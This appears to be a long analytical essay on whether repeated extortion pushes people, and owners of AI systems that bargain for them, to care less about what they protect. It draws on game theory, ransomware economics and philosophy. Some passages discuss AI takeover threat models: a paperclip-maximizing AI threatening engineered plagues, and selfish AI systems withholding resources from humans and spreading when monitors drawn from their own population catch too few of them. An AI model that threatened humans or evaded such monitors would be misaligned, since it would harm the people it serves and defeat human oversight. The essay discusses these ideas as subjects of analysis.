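# Whether repeated extortion pushes people and AI owners to care less about what they protect

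## Extortion, and what caring about something costs

Extortion means demanding something by threatening a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to inflict. Kidnappers extort families, armed groups extort governments, and criminals who lock other people's computer files extort students and universities. They all depend on the victim caring about what is threatened, so one possible defence is to care less. But a family or state that has taught itself not to mind losing someone may also stop looking after that person when there is no threat, which would defeat the purpose of the defence. Whether repeated threats push people to care less matters for families and governments, and lately also for the owners of AI systems that bargain on their behalf.

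### What counts as extortion

The most important part of the definition is that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do the harm. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats operate, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to herself of $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Without the prospect of that $1,000, she would never press it. Both are better off if Bob pays than if Alice presses the button, just as a buyer and seller both gain from agreeing on a sale, and the essay concedes that the payoffs alone do not separate extortion from trade. The two differ in their starting points, because a trade improves on what each side would have done anyway, while Alice's threat leaves Bob worse off than if she had no button. Retaliation differs from both because it responds to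 a harm that the other side has already done.

The starting point can be hard to determine. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion of anyone who would otherwise have walked past, yet most people have reason to want such a law.

American federal law uses a narrower definition, limited to property. The Third Circuit's *Hobbs Act Extortion and Robbery (18 U.S.C. § 1951)* (2025), a set of model jury instructions from a federal appeals court, defines extortion as obtaining someone's property or money with their consent, when that consent is brought about by actual or threatened force, violence or fear. The word "consent" fits because an extortionist needs the victim to make a choice. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book on military threats, similarly distinguishes coercion from brute force. Force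 works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but coercion requires a victim with something to lose and a coercer who knows what the victim treasures. Giving in must also be less bad for the victim than the threatened harm, or the victim has no reason to do it.

### Why it works only on those who care

If malicious software encrypts a laptop that holds someone's only photographs of a dead parent, and a message offers the key for a few hundred pounds, the owner will think hard about paying. If the same software locks the laptop of a neighbour who used it for watching films and was going to wipe it next week anyway, the neighbour will delete the message. The same attack gives the criminals power only over the person who cares about the files.

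Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020) point out in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* that only the maximum a victim would pay matters to the criminals, whatever the victim's reason. They asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Kent, how much they would pay to recover lost files and how much compensation they would want for losing them. People would pay £103 on average, with a median of £50, but wanted an average of £719 in compensation. Based on the compensation answers, the most profitable single ransom was about £950. Only about one victim in ten would pay it, but it would earn roughly £99 per victim, against £60 for a ransom of £150, which four in ten would pay. The criminals therefore do best by setting their price for the people who care most. This pattern is more interesting than the amounts, because a pilot survey of people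 with an average age of 24 is a poor guide to what the public would pay.

A backup would have protected the photographs without anyone having to love them less. Many of the things people care about have no backup.

In this report, the hostage is whatever is under threat, such as a person, a town or a folder of photographs. The owner is the person, group or state whose values are at stake (usually called the "principal" in the technical literature). A human-centred owner wants particular people, places and ways of life to survive, as well as wanting resources, and so has many possible hostages. A growth maximizer values only the growth of its own resources or power. An extortionist can still threaten its resources, as Alice threatened Bob's, but gains nothing by threatening its home town.

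Owners often bargain through a person or AI system that decides for them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), a paper on how such systems might avoid failed bargains, starts from the expectation that AI will increasingly advise people or decide for them, including in dealings with other agents. An AI system that faithfully obeys its owner can be extorted through anything the owner cares about, because a threat to any of it gives the system a reason to give in. The owner can rebuild the system to care about less, which is far easier than rebuilding a person, and may feel pressure to do so if rivals use systems that care only about growth.

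Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-term future is likely to be, warns that people with good values could lose most of what they own to extortion, even if nobody ever carries out a threat. In its example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can extract resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat a great many animals. This possibility bears on a wider debate about value erosion, in which competitive pressure causes people to lose values they would have wanted to keep. It also bears on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that owners with good values can keep their share by copying whatever a rival does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that good values may lose to ones bent on growth for its own sake.

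### The most an extortionist can take

Suppose the hostage is worth *v* to the owner. If the owner does not pay, it expects the extortionist to carry out the threat with probability *q*. When making decisions, the owner gives the hostage a weight *w* between 0 (indifference) and 1 (full concern), and the extortionist can see this weight. The owner therefore values its expected loss from refusing at *qwv*. It will pay up to that amount but no more, so *qwv* is the most that anyone can extort.

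Suppose *v* is 100, *q* is 0.8, and mounting a threat costs the extortionist 25 in preparation and risk. An owner who cares fully (*w* = 1) will pay up to 80, leaving the extortionist a profit of up to 55. An owner who has come to care a quarter as much (*w* = 0.25) will pay at most 20, so the extortionist would lose at least 5 and has no reason to make the threat. The extortionist can at best break even when *w* is 0.3125, because the most the owner will then pay is 25.

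This is a simplified relative of a kidnapping model by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, which Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019) adapted to ransomware in *To pay or not*. In their version too, the best ransom rises in proportion to the value the victim puts on the files, and a criminal has no reason to attack someone who puts no value on them. They also allow for haggling, with the risk that a low offer provokes the criminal into destroying the files. Suppose the police never catch anyone, and the victim thinks that offering nothing would lead to destruction half the time. The best demand is then a third of what the files are worth to the victim, where *qwv* would give a half. So *qwv* is an upper limit, and haggling lowers the actual demand. The best demand depends on the victim's beliefs as well as on the value of the files. If the victim sees no risk of destruction, it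 falls to zero, because the victim knows the criminal would rather take a small sum than none.

The argument depends on the extortionist being able to see *w*. In the ransomware calculation, the criminals cannot tell one victim from another, so at a ransom of £950 the nine in ten who will not pay still lose their files. Their private indifference spared them the ransom but did not prevent the attack. Some criminals do examine a victim's data before setting a price. The operators of GandCrab, a family of ransomware that Hernandez-Castro and colleagues describe, adjusted the demand to the types of file on the machine and the size of the database.

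### What indifference costs when nobody is threatening

Even without an extortionist, the owner might have to decide whether to spend 40 to protect the hostage from an ordinary danger, such as a flood, that would otherwise destroy it. At *w* = 1, the owner spends 40 to keep something worth 100 and comes out 60 ahead. At *w* = 0.25, the hostage counts for only 25 in the owner's decisions, so the owner keeps its money and the flood destroys the hostage. By its original values, the owner is then 60 worse off than if it had protected the hostage.

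| | Full concern (*w* = 1) | Reduced concern (*w* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Most an extortionist can take | 80 | 20 |
| Extortionist's best result after costs of 25 | gain of 55 | loss of 5 |
| Does the owner spend 40 on flood protection? | yes | no |
| Benefit the owner forgoes, by its original values | none | 60 |

Whether it is better to care less depends on how often threats and peaceful chances to protect the hostage come up. The caring owner loses up to 80 with every threat, and the indifferent owner loses 60 with every missed chance to protect the hostage. Three threats come to 240, as do four missed chances, so caring less is better only if there are more than three threats for every four peaceful chances. That rate of extortion would be extraordinary for most people and for most of what they love.

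The break-even ratio is based on an extortionist who always gets the full 80. If the extortionist settles for 50, the ratio rises to six threats for every five opportunities. It falls if some of the missed opportunities are worth less. Protection costing 90, for example, would have yielded a gain of only 10. An owner could also become only partly indifferent. At *w* = 0.5, the owner would still pay for the flood defences, and no extortionist could take more than 40. But a threat costs only 25 to mount, so the threats would keep coming.

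A harder problem to fix is that an owner whose concern has fallen no longer sees the loss. The owner at *w* = 0.25 counts turning down the flood defences as a saving of 15, because they cost 40 and it now values them at 25. The threats have stopped, and nothing in its accounts shows that it made a mistake. If someone proposed going back to full concern, the owner would judge the proposal by its present values and conclude that it would bring more extortion and a series of overpriced flood defences.

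All of this follows from the owner using one weight for both kinds of decision. The worked example assumes total spillover, meaning that indifference adopted against threats spreads to every decision where nobody is threatening anything. If the low weight affected only one in four of those peaceful decisions, the break-even would drop to three threats for every sixteen opportunities. With no spillover, the flood defences would still be built. Much therefore depends on whether people, institutions and machines can confine such a change to their decisions about threats, which can only be determined empirically.

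### Caring less and conceding less

Schelling (1980, first published 1960) uses an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* that separates valuing something less from committing not to pay more for it, a distinction the model has not yet made. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to convince the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. Since true claims are easier to prove than false ones, he might make this one true by lowering the house's value to him. If he values it because it is near his business, he can move the business. The seller then gives way, but the buyer is no better off, because he has paid $16,000 for a house that is now worth $16,000 to him. He could instead make an irrevocable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The seller gives way again, and the buyer pays $16,000 for a house that is still worth $20,000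 to him.

When the owner moves the business, the value they place on the thing at stake falls. In the bet, the owner concedes less by adopting a policy of refusing demands, but values the thing as much as ever. In the hostage case, if extortionists believe that a fully caring owner will never pay, they leave that owner alone, just as they do the owner at *w* = 0.25. The fully caring owner also still spends the 40 when the flood comes. A refusal that extortionists believe therefore deters them as well as indifference does without making the owner care less, so it is better than indifference at any ratio of threats to peaceful opportunities.

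The difficulty is getting extortionists to believe that the caring owner will refuse. If the demand is 60, that owner would rather pay than face an expected loss of 80, and the extortionist can work this out. Cartwright and colleagues describe a victim's threat not to pay, in a single encounter of this kind, as "non-credible". The owner at *w* = 0.25 values its expected loss from refusing at only 20, so it will refuse a demand for 60 even without a prior commitment.

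Owners who care can make a refusal believable without lowering *w*. Cartwright and colleagues acknowledge that reputation can help, since an owner who expects many more demands has a reason to refuse the present one. A public vow never to pay can also help, according to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, because the owner would lose credibility by breaking it. Schelling mentioned rougher methods, such as having one's assets legally impounded or breaking the hand that signs the cheques, and he saw the logic in England's former practice of punishing people who paid off pirates raiding the coast.

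Vows to refuse do not always hold. Cartwright and colleagues cite a finding that democratic governments are more likely to pay terrorists' ransoms before elections, when such vows lose force. An extortionist may also decide to test a refusal, and an owner who keeps its word then loses the hostage with probability *q* and feels the full loss. Even perfect insight on both sides might not help. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code and finds two outcomes about equally plausible. The threatener may foresee a refusal and stay away, or it may commit first, so that the victim foresees the harm and pays.

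Repeated extortion therefore pushes owners to actually care less only when extortionists don't believe their refusals. A real change of values then has an advantage over a promise to refuse, because it needs no enforcement. Pretending to care less would be easier than either, if the owner could hide its true values from an extortionist who has every reason to look for them.

### Three routes to indifference

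Owners can lower *w* directly by cultivating indifference. Schelling reported, noting that he knew it only at second hand, that patients in mental hospitals often seemed to cultivate values that weakened disciplinary threats, such as a careless attitude towards their own injuries.

An owner can instead keep its own values and hand its decisions to an indifferent delegate. Schelling observed that drivers at an intersection threaten one another with a collision, and that the threat fails against an unmanned vehicle. An indifferent delegate resists threats in a similar way, because the extortionist has to deal with a delegate whose *w* is close to zero, even though the owner still cares. How the hostage fares when nobody is making threats depends on what else the delegate decides. An owner who lets it handle only ransom demands risks little spillover, while one who also gives it the flood budget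 exposes the hostage to the full effects of its indifference. Economists study the choice of an agent whose preferences differ from one's own in a theory of delegation. Some AI researchers hope to avoid indifference altogether by giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra and harmless concern for extortionists to threaten instead of the owner's real values.

The remaining route is to write off the hostage, treating them as already lost so that threats to them no longer affect decisions. In the model, this sets *v* to zero for one hostage. It need not change how the owner feels about anyone else, so it seems more contained than a general hardening. But the hostage may be alive and recoverable, and an owner who has written them off has little reason to keep looking for ways to get them back.

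The values of *v* and *w* are unknown in real cases, so four plainer questions have to stand in for them. Did the owner change its values, its delegate, or only its readiness to pay? Did the change affect only how it responded to threats, or also decisions that involved no threat? Could the owner undo the change, given that an owner who has come to care less may see no reason to try? And did somebody with the power to protect the hostage still want to?

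## The argument that competition favours owners with nothing to lose

An owner who pays one ransom is poorer, but may otherwise carry on as before. The stakes are higher when many owners compete for resources over a long time, and some of them care about fragile things while others want only to grow. Ransoms, and the cost of avoiding them, could then decide who ends up with most of the world's wealth and power. The argument has six steps:

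1. Owners compete for resources and influence, and those who gain more of them have more say over the future.
2. Human-centred owners have hostages, which they must either protect or pay for. Growth maximizers have only their resources to lose.
3. Human-centred owners cannot restore the balance by making equivalent threats of their own.
4. Human-centred owners therefore grow more slowly.
5. Nothing prevents the difference from building up.
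6. In the end, human-centred owners either have little influence left or have kept it by ceasing to be human-centred.

The steps in this argument come from several authors, most of whom were writing about a future in which AI systems do most of the work and compete on behalf of their owners.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The main reason to think values don't affect who wins is that anybody can copy a winning strategy. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which AI systems with their own goals control 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. Drawing on an argument by Jessica Taylor, he imagined the humans divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems and as much skill at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so humans should keep 99%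 of the influence in total.

The argument works only if humans can match whatever the AI systems do. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent one that would win them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. Making money is easy to copy, since an AI working for humans can make the same investments as its rival and pay the profits to them. Favouring business partners who share one's values is harder to copy, because it works only if such partners are common, so only a majority can copy it.

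Christiano considers the assumption close enough to the truth to act on, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may not manage to build AI that pursues human goals at all. But several of the others could still happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, because they arise from what the owner wants.

### Where copying fails

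Because humans are fragile, an AI system that cared only about making paperclips (a stock example of a pointless goal) could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Humans could threaten the machines in return, and Christiano allows that the machines' reliance on complicated infrastructure might be the greater weakness. But an AI that does whatever certain people want needs those people alive to tell it what they want. As an extreme measure, he thinks its owners could go into cold storage and wake up later, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that made this necessary. A rival could also attack such an AI by changing its owners' minds, and the owners could protect themselves by talking to other people only under strict controls. With either defence, the owners would lose much of what they wanted to stay safe for.

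Bargaining over the whole world is another exception. Suppose that 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and Christiano sees no way for the 99% to make the same threat. The majority would be giving up nearly everything, while the minority would be destroying a world that was mostly going to serve other people's values. Taylor's symmetry argument was about games in which players divide a fixed total, so it does not cover cases where one can destroy it. Christiano is unsure how serious this problem is, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

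He is less worried about recklessness. Owners who do not care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous technologies that more cautious owners avoid, or make commitments that risk lasting damage. But he thinks causing human extinction is much easier on purpose than by accident, so carelessness adds little to the danger from people who want to kill everyone. He notes that this depends on the available technology and could change.

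The last exception involves no threats. People care about many things besides their influence over the distant future. If the AI systems with 1% of resources spend everything on gaining influence, and the humans with 99% spend only a tenth of what they have, the AI systems spend 1 unit for every 9.9 the humans spend, and could end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which a majority might reverse by taxing savers. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai doubted that it would happen only once, and thought that even one such loss could waste much of the future's potential value. Whether it happens only once matters because the argument depends on a disadvantage that keeps recurring.

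Forethought's warning about extortion supports the third step in the argument, that human-centred owners cannot make equivalent threats. It suggests that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others. If so, they would mostly be the ones paying, and those who make threats would mostly be the ones paid. Threats that somebody carried out could be worse still. On many moral views, terrible things count for more than good things of the same size, so most of the value of the future could disappear even if only a small fraction of the world's resources went into carrying out threats. Forethought describes what could happen but does not estimate how often anyone would make such threats, and it acknowledges that it has not looked into the problem closely.

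### Owners who want growth for its own sake

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, Carlsmith considered "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for no further purpose. He imagined an agent with these values arriving in a new galaxy and burning most of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. Someone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people, or even with paperclips, would not do this, because they would want its resources for that purpose. If burning galaxies gives even a small advantage in speed, they will fall behind agents that do burn them.

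Carlsmith separates this from an ordinary arms race. Two countries that arm themselves out of fear of each other would both rather spend the money on something else, so both have a reason to negotiate. The paperclip maker and the friend of humanity could likewise agree not to burn galaxies, but the locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn them. He adds that good values may bring particular vulnerabilities, such as a need to protect frail biological humans, and that good people may refuse to lie, cheat or steal while their rivals do.

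The pressure that competition puts on owners who are not locusts is more relevant to the effects of extortion. Carlsmith suggests that an owner who starts to value useful things such as money or power for their own sake may gain a competitive advantage, and that competition will then select for this attitude. For example, a charity set up to protect a wetland might build up an endowment to pay for the work. Trustees who come to measure success by the size of the endowment will spend less on the wetland, and the endowment will grow faster. If charities compete for donors by the size of their funds, the ones with such trustees will do well, even if nobody decides to stop caring about wetlands.

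When questioned by his audience, Carlsmith admitted that picking the rival from every possible set of values was a little like cheating. Some conceivable rival probably has an advantage over owners with good values, but such a rival may never exist. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and an owner with nothing to lose might likewise win some contests and do badly in others.

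### Losing ground or changing to keep up

These authors fear value erosion. In *AI Governance*, a 2022 overview of the field, Dafoe says it arises in high-stakes contests where something of value conflicts with performance, which puts decision makers under pressure to sacrifice it. He mentions the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for an appearance before Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up the company, Zuckerberg was to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe traces the concern to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, and fears that unchecked competition could pull humanity towards whatever is most adaptive instead of what is good.

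A common objection is that centuries of competition have left people richer and freer. Dafoe replies that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming, and that the gains since the industrial revolution may have come because economies needed educated, free workers. If AI makes those workers unnecessary, the trend could end.

Farming is also the main historical example in Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper on how competition might take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers ate worse and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves.

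Some of the hunter-gatherers died or moved away as farmers replaced them, but they did not necessarily change what they valued. Others kept their place by taking up farming, which changed how they lived. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, draws a similar distinction for countries and companies. Reckless ones may get ahead by taking shortcuts on safety, and more conscientious ones may lower their standards to keep up. The essay also lists new opportunities for blackmail among the pressures that could favour aggressive and uncooperative behaviour.

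This distinction is essential for judging whether extortion makes people care less. An owner who falls behind competitors still wants to protect the hostage but has less to protect it with. An owner who changes to keep up has the means but may no longer want to. In both cases fewer of the world's resources go into protecting what people used to care about, so an outsider could not tell the two apart from spending alone. Evidence that caring owners are getting poorer therefore does not show that anyone has started to care less. A change in behaviour does not show it either, since a band of hunters who took up farming may have gone on preferring the old life, and an owner may refuse a ransom and still love the hostage.

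### How quickly a small difference adds up

Suppose that human-centred owners start with 99% of the world's resources and growth maximizers with 1%, and that the growth maximizers' resources grow faster by a constant 1 percentage point a year. The human-centred owners start with 99 times as much, and this ratio shrinks by a factor of *e* to the power 0.01*t* over *t* years. The two groups are therefore level after ln(99)/0.01 years, or about 460. If the difference in growth rates is 10 percentage points, it takes about 46 years.

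| Years at a 1-point gap | Years at a 10-point gap | Growth maximizers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 20 | 6.9% |
| 300 | 30 | 17% |
| 400 | 40 | 36% |
| 460 | 46 | 50% |
| 600 | 60 | 80% |

The growth maximizers look unimportant for most of this time. At the smaller gap, they still have less than 7% after 200 years, but they have 80% after 600. Gaps of this size are plausible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if the American economy had grown at 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of about 3%, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

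The result depends heavily on the gap staying constant, as it would if human-centred owners spent 1% of their wealth on their hostages every year, however rich they became. But many costs of caring, such as the cost of a flood barrier, do not rise with the owner's wealth. Suppose everyone's wealth earns 3% a year, and protecting hostages costs a fixed sum each year equal to 1% of the human-centred owners' initial wealth. The gap is then 1 percentage point in the first year but shrinks as they grow richer, and the growth maximizers' share never rises above about 1.5%. Extortion is one reason to expect the costs to rise with wealth, because richer owners can usually pay more to save what they love.

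Ransoms also shift resources faster than protection does, because the extortionist gains what the victim loses. If everyone's wealth grows at the same rate, but growth maximizers extort 1% of the human-centred owners' wealth each year, the two sides have equal wealth after about 68 years. But this assumes that a small group can extort an extraordinary amount, enough to nearly double its wealth in the first year. At the extreme, Christiano's minority with a threat to destroy the world would get its half at once.

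Growth may also accelerate. In an illustration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, two economies follow the same accelerating path, and the leader's only advantage is that it is a step ahead. It is about 20 times larger than the other at one point and about 150 times larger a little later. The essay presents this as a way for a small group to come to dominate everyone else, but a human-centred majority with the head start would benefit in the same way. Its lead might grow by more than it loses by having things others can threaten.

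The calculation therefore shows that a small disadvantage is enough to reverse a 99% majority if it is permanent, grows in proportion to wealth and meets no resistance. It is not evidence that caring brings such a disadvantage, and several replies to the argument are about resistance.

### A majority can stop a minority

Christiano himself replies that a majority does not have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it. The 99% can tax savers, and they can also ban engineered plagues. Laws against extortion already work this way, and they do not require victims to care less about what they protect.

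Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, worked out how large the punishment has to be in a model of competing AI systems. Some systems leave a share of their resources to humans, while others keep everything, and each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. Monitors catch a selfish system with some probability and take a fraction of its resources. The selfish kind spreads if its expected loss (the probability of being caught times the fraction taken) is smaller than the share that the generous systems give away.

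Suppose the generous systems leave 10% of their resources to humans, and monitors catch half of the selfish ones and take 30% of theirs. The selfish systems' expected loss is 15%, more than the generous ones give away, so the selfish systems die out. If monitors catch only a quarter, the expected loss falls to 7.5% and the selfish systems spread. Mohseni also considers monitors that come from the same population as the systems they watch, so detection gets worse as selfish systems become more common. With the first set of numbers, selfish systems then die out if they start below a third of the population and take over if they start above it. The model is about generosity, not extortion, but spending on hostages has the same effect as giving resources away. For the majority who care to keep their share, owners who don't care must lose at least as much to penalties, on average, as the majority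 spend on hostages.

Christiano's reply works well against a gradual loss of share, because a majority that shrinks over centuries has time to act. It works less well against threats, because once a minority can destroy something, trying to stop it may bring about the destruction. The majority therefore has to step in while the minority is still harmless, which requires closely supervising people who have not yet done anything wrong. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over locust-like values, but he finds the prospect frightening and warns that it could end in tyranny or stagnation. Forethought is not sure that rival groups would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. A majority can probably keep its share, but it may have to give up some of the freedoms it wanted to protect.

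### When defence is easier than attack

Competition matters less if owners can keep what they have without matching their rivals. Assadi names strong defensive advantage as one of three things that could prevent a future nobody chose, along with a world government and close cooperation between many powers. A community whose defences no one can breach can spend its money on whatever it likes, even while its neighbours grow faster.

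The case for easy defence is strongest in space. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, star systems appear to favour the defender, partly because they are so far apart. Someone who commented on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will have the advantage at about 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. Where defence is easy, whoever arrives first can stay for good, which rewards the owners who leave soonest and spend the least time considering where to go.

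Defences are of limited use against extortion, because an extortionist only has to harm something the victim cares about, and that may lie outside the area being defended. In Forethought's example of threatened animals, Alice could mistreat her own animals on her own land, and no fortification around Bob's property would stop her. Easy defence therefore protects owners who care about their own homes and families much better than owners who care about suffering wherever it happens, so the latter remain the easiest to extort.

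### Caring as a reason to fight

Caring has so far been described as a weakness, but the economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that strong feelings can also protect the people who have them. He gives the example of a man whose $200 briefcase might be stolen, and who would lose $300 in earnings if he took the thief to court. A thief who knows that the owner thinks only about money can steal the briefcase safely, but he will leave it alone if he knows that the owner would be furious enough to go to court whatever it cost. The angry owner then keeps his briefcase without having to go to court. This works only if the thief can recognise the anger beforehand, and Frank thought that emotions often show in ways that are hard to fake.

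Caring about something can help an owner keep it, which counts against the claim that owners with nothing to lose have the advantage. An owner who did not care about a town would have no reason to fight an expensive war for it, so a rival could take it by making the war expensive enough. Someone who loved the town might keep fighting even after the war had cost more than the town was worth, and rivals who expected this might never attack.

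Frank's argument works best when the owner can still defend what is threatened. It is less reassuring when the extortionist already holds a hostage and can kill the hostage at any moment. The owner then usually feels both anger at the kidnapper, which is a reason to refuse, and love for the hostage, which is a reason to pay, so the kidnapper has to guess which feeling is stronger. Attachment makes resistance believable only if it makes the owner willing to fight or punish.

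### Whether extortion survives in evolving populations

Game theorists have studied a related question in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. In a common version, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies they called extortionate. A player using one cooperates just often enough to keep their average gain over 1 point per round at a fixed multiple of the other player's.

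The payoff formulas in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) imply that an extortioner who demands four times the other player's gain averages about 3.9 points against someone who always cooperates, while the cooperator gets about 1.7. The cooperator would earn only 1 point by never cooperating, so a player who cares only about points gives in.

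The behaviour in these games is extortion in a looser sense than kidnapping, because the extortioner punishes the other player by refusing to cooperate, which would benefit the extortioner in a single round anyway. The results help show when demanding an unfair share succeeds as a way to compete, but they cannot show how often people would threaten hostages.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Extortioners did not last in any but very small populations. As they spread, they met one another more often, and two extortioners get only the points for mutual refusal. They did help to break up populations in which nobody cooperated, but more cooperative strategies then replaced them. With the values used in the simulations, extortion lasted only in populations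 of up to about ten players, because in a small group scoring higher than one's neighbour matters more than scoring well.

Small populations may be the more relevant case for the argument about competition, because its conclusion is about shares of influence, and an owner's share grows if everyone else loses more. A few great powers or AI companies competing for first place are closer to a group of ten than to a large population. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, an experiment with human players, supports this concern. As its title indicates, extortion was harder to eliminate through punishment when players earned a bonus for being more competitive.

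Without such a bonus, people resisted extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners finished ahead of every person they played, but earned less overall than the generous partners. People lost points by refusing to cooperate fully with the extortioners, but the extortioners lost more. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalysed data from an experiment of this kind, notes that participants would have earned most by cooperating in every round, even with the extortionate program, and that they did not know they were playing a computer program. Full cooperation would also have produced the most unequal result, and a concern for fairness explains the refusals better than self-interest does.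 This fits Frank's view that people who care about more than their own gains can be harder to exploit.

Later work describes strategies that make such resistance worthwhile. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner facing it gets the most points by offering a fair split. Against such a strategy, an extortioner gets fewer points the more it demands. Chen, Geng and colleagues then tested one of these strategies on a grid where players compete with their immediate neighbours. When extortioners faced only unconditional cooperators, those making large enough demands could make up about half of the population. When unbending players were also present, extortioners could not dominate however much they demanded, and in a simulation where they demanded four times the other player's gain, their share fell below a third. The unbending players limited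 the extortioners' spread by conceding less, even though they valued points exactly as much as everyone else did.

Extortion is harder to resist when power is unequal. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that extortion emerged readily once some players had a stronger position than others. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* describes another unequal game, in which players in the better position could demand more than an equal split and still win their partners' cooperation, as long as they cooperated often enough themselves. If an AI system with nothing to lose threatened a fragile human population, power would be unequal in the same way.

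How players change strategy also affects whether extortion survives. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) reports simulations on networks in which extortion died out when players copied one another, but could survive alongside four other strategies when players considered only their own immediate advantage. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) cautions that most studies test extortion against one chosen set of opponents. No such study is enough to show that extortion always fails or always wins.

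Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also modelled two separate populations that play against each other, such as animals and the microbes living inside them. When both adapted at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, they did better at first. In the long run, however, the hosts learned to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average, because the microbes adapted so readily that the hosts gained by holding out. A human-centred owner could be the slower side, and so may have reason not to change in order to keep up.

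## Making oneself ignore threats: thought experiments by Parfit and Kavka

Even an owner with no interest in keeping up with growth maximizers may want to become harder to threaten. In the 1970s and 1980s several philosophers, most of them thinking about nuclear weapons, asked whether it could be rational, or right, to alter one's own mind for that purpose. Their invented examples help to work out what such a change would have to be like and what drawbacks it could have, but they cannot show what people actually do under threat.

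### A robbery and an island

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who keeps gold in a safe at home. A robber breaks in and hears him calling the police, who need at least fifteen minutes to arrive. The robber orders the man to open the safe, and threatens to start shooting his children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes. If the man hands it over, the robber might still kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car to the police, but if the man refuses, the robber might kill one child to show that he is serious.

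The man remembers reading Schelling and drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. Soon he reels about the room and tells the robber that he loves his children and would therefore like them killed. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. No threat will now get the safe open, so the robber can only run away. The robber also has less reason to kill anyone, since a man in this state is unlikely to note down his number plate. The man might hurt himself or his children before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, and Parfit thinks this risk is small compared with the risk that the robber would have killed them all.

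Parfit imagines two people on an island. Neither can deceive the other, and each does only what he expects to be best for himself. One of them then turns himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, even when doing so would be worse for both of them. He forces the other man to work as his slave by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. The slave would not help himself by killing the threat-fulfiller, because the bomb will explode unless the threat-fulfiller regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on the threat-fulfiller's power is that he must leave the slave a life worth living, since otherwise the slave would lose nothing by refusing.

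The slave frees himself by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who ignores every threat whatever the consequences. The bomb's owner can see the change and knows that another threat would end in an explosion, so he stops making them. One day he forgets this and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut that the former slave has just picked. The threat-ignorer knows that refusing will kill them both, but he refuses anyway, and the bomb goes off.

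The islander changed how he responded to threats, so he conceded less while valuing his life as much as before. The father's case is odder because he still says he loves his children, but while the drug lasts, harm to them gives him no reason to do anything sensible.

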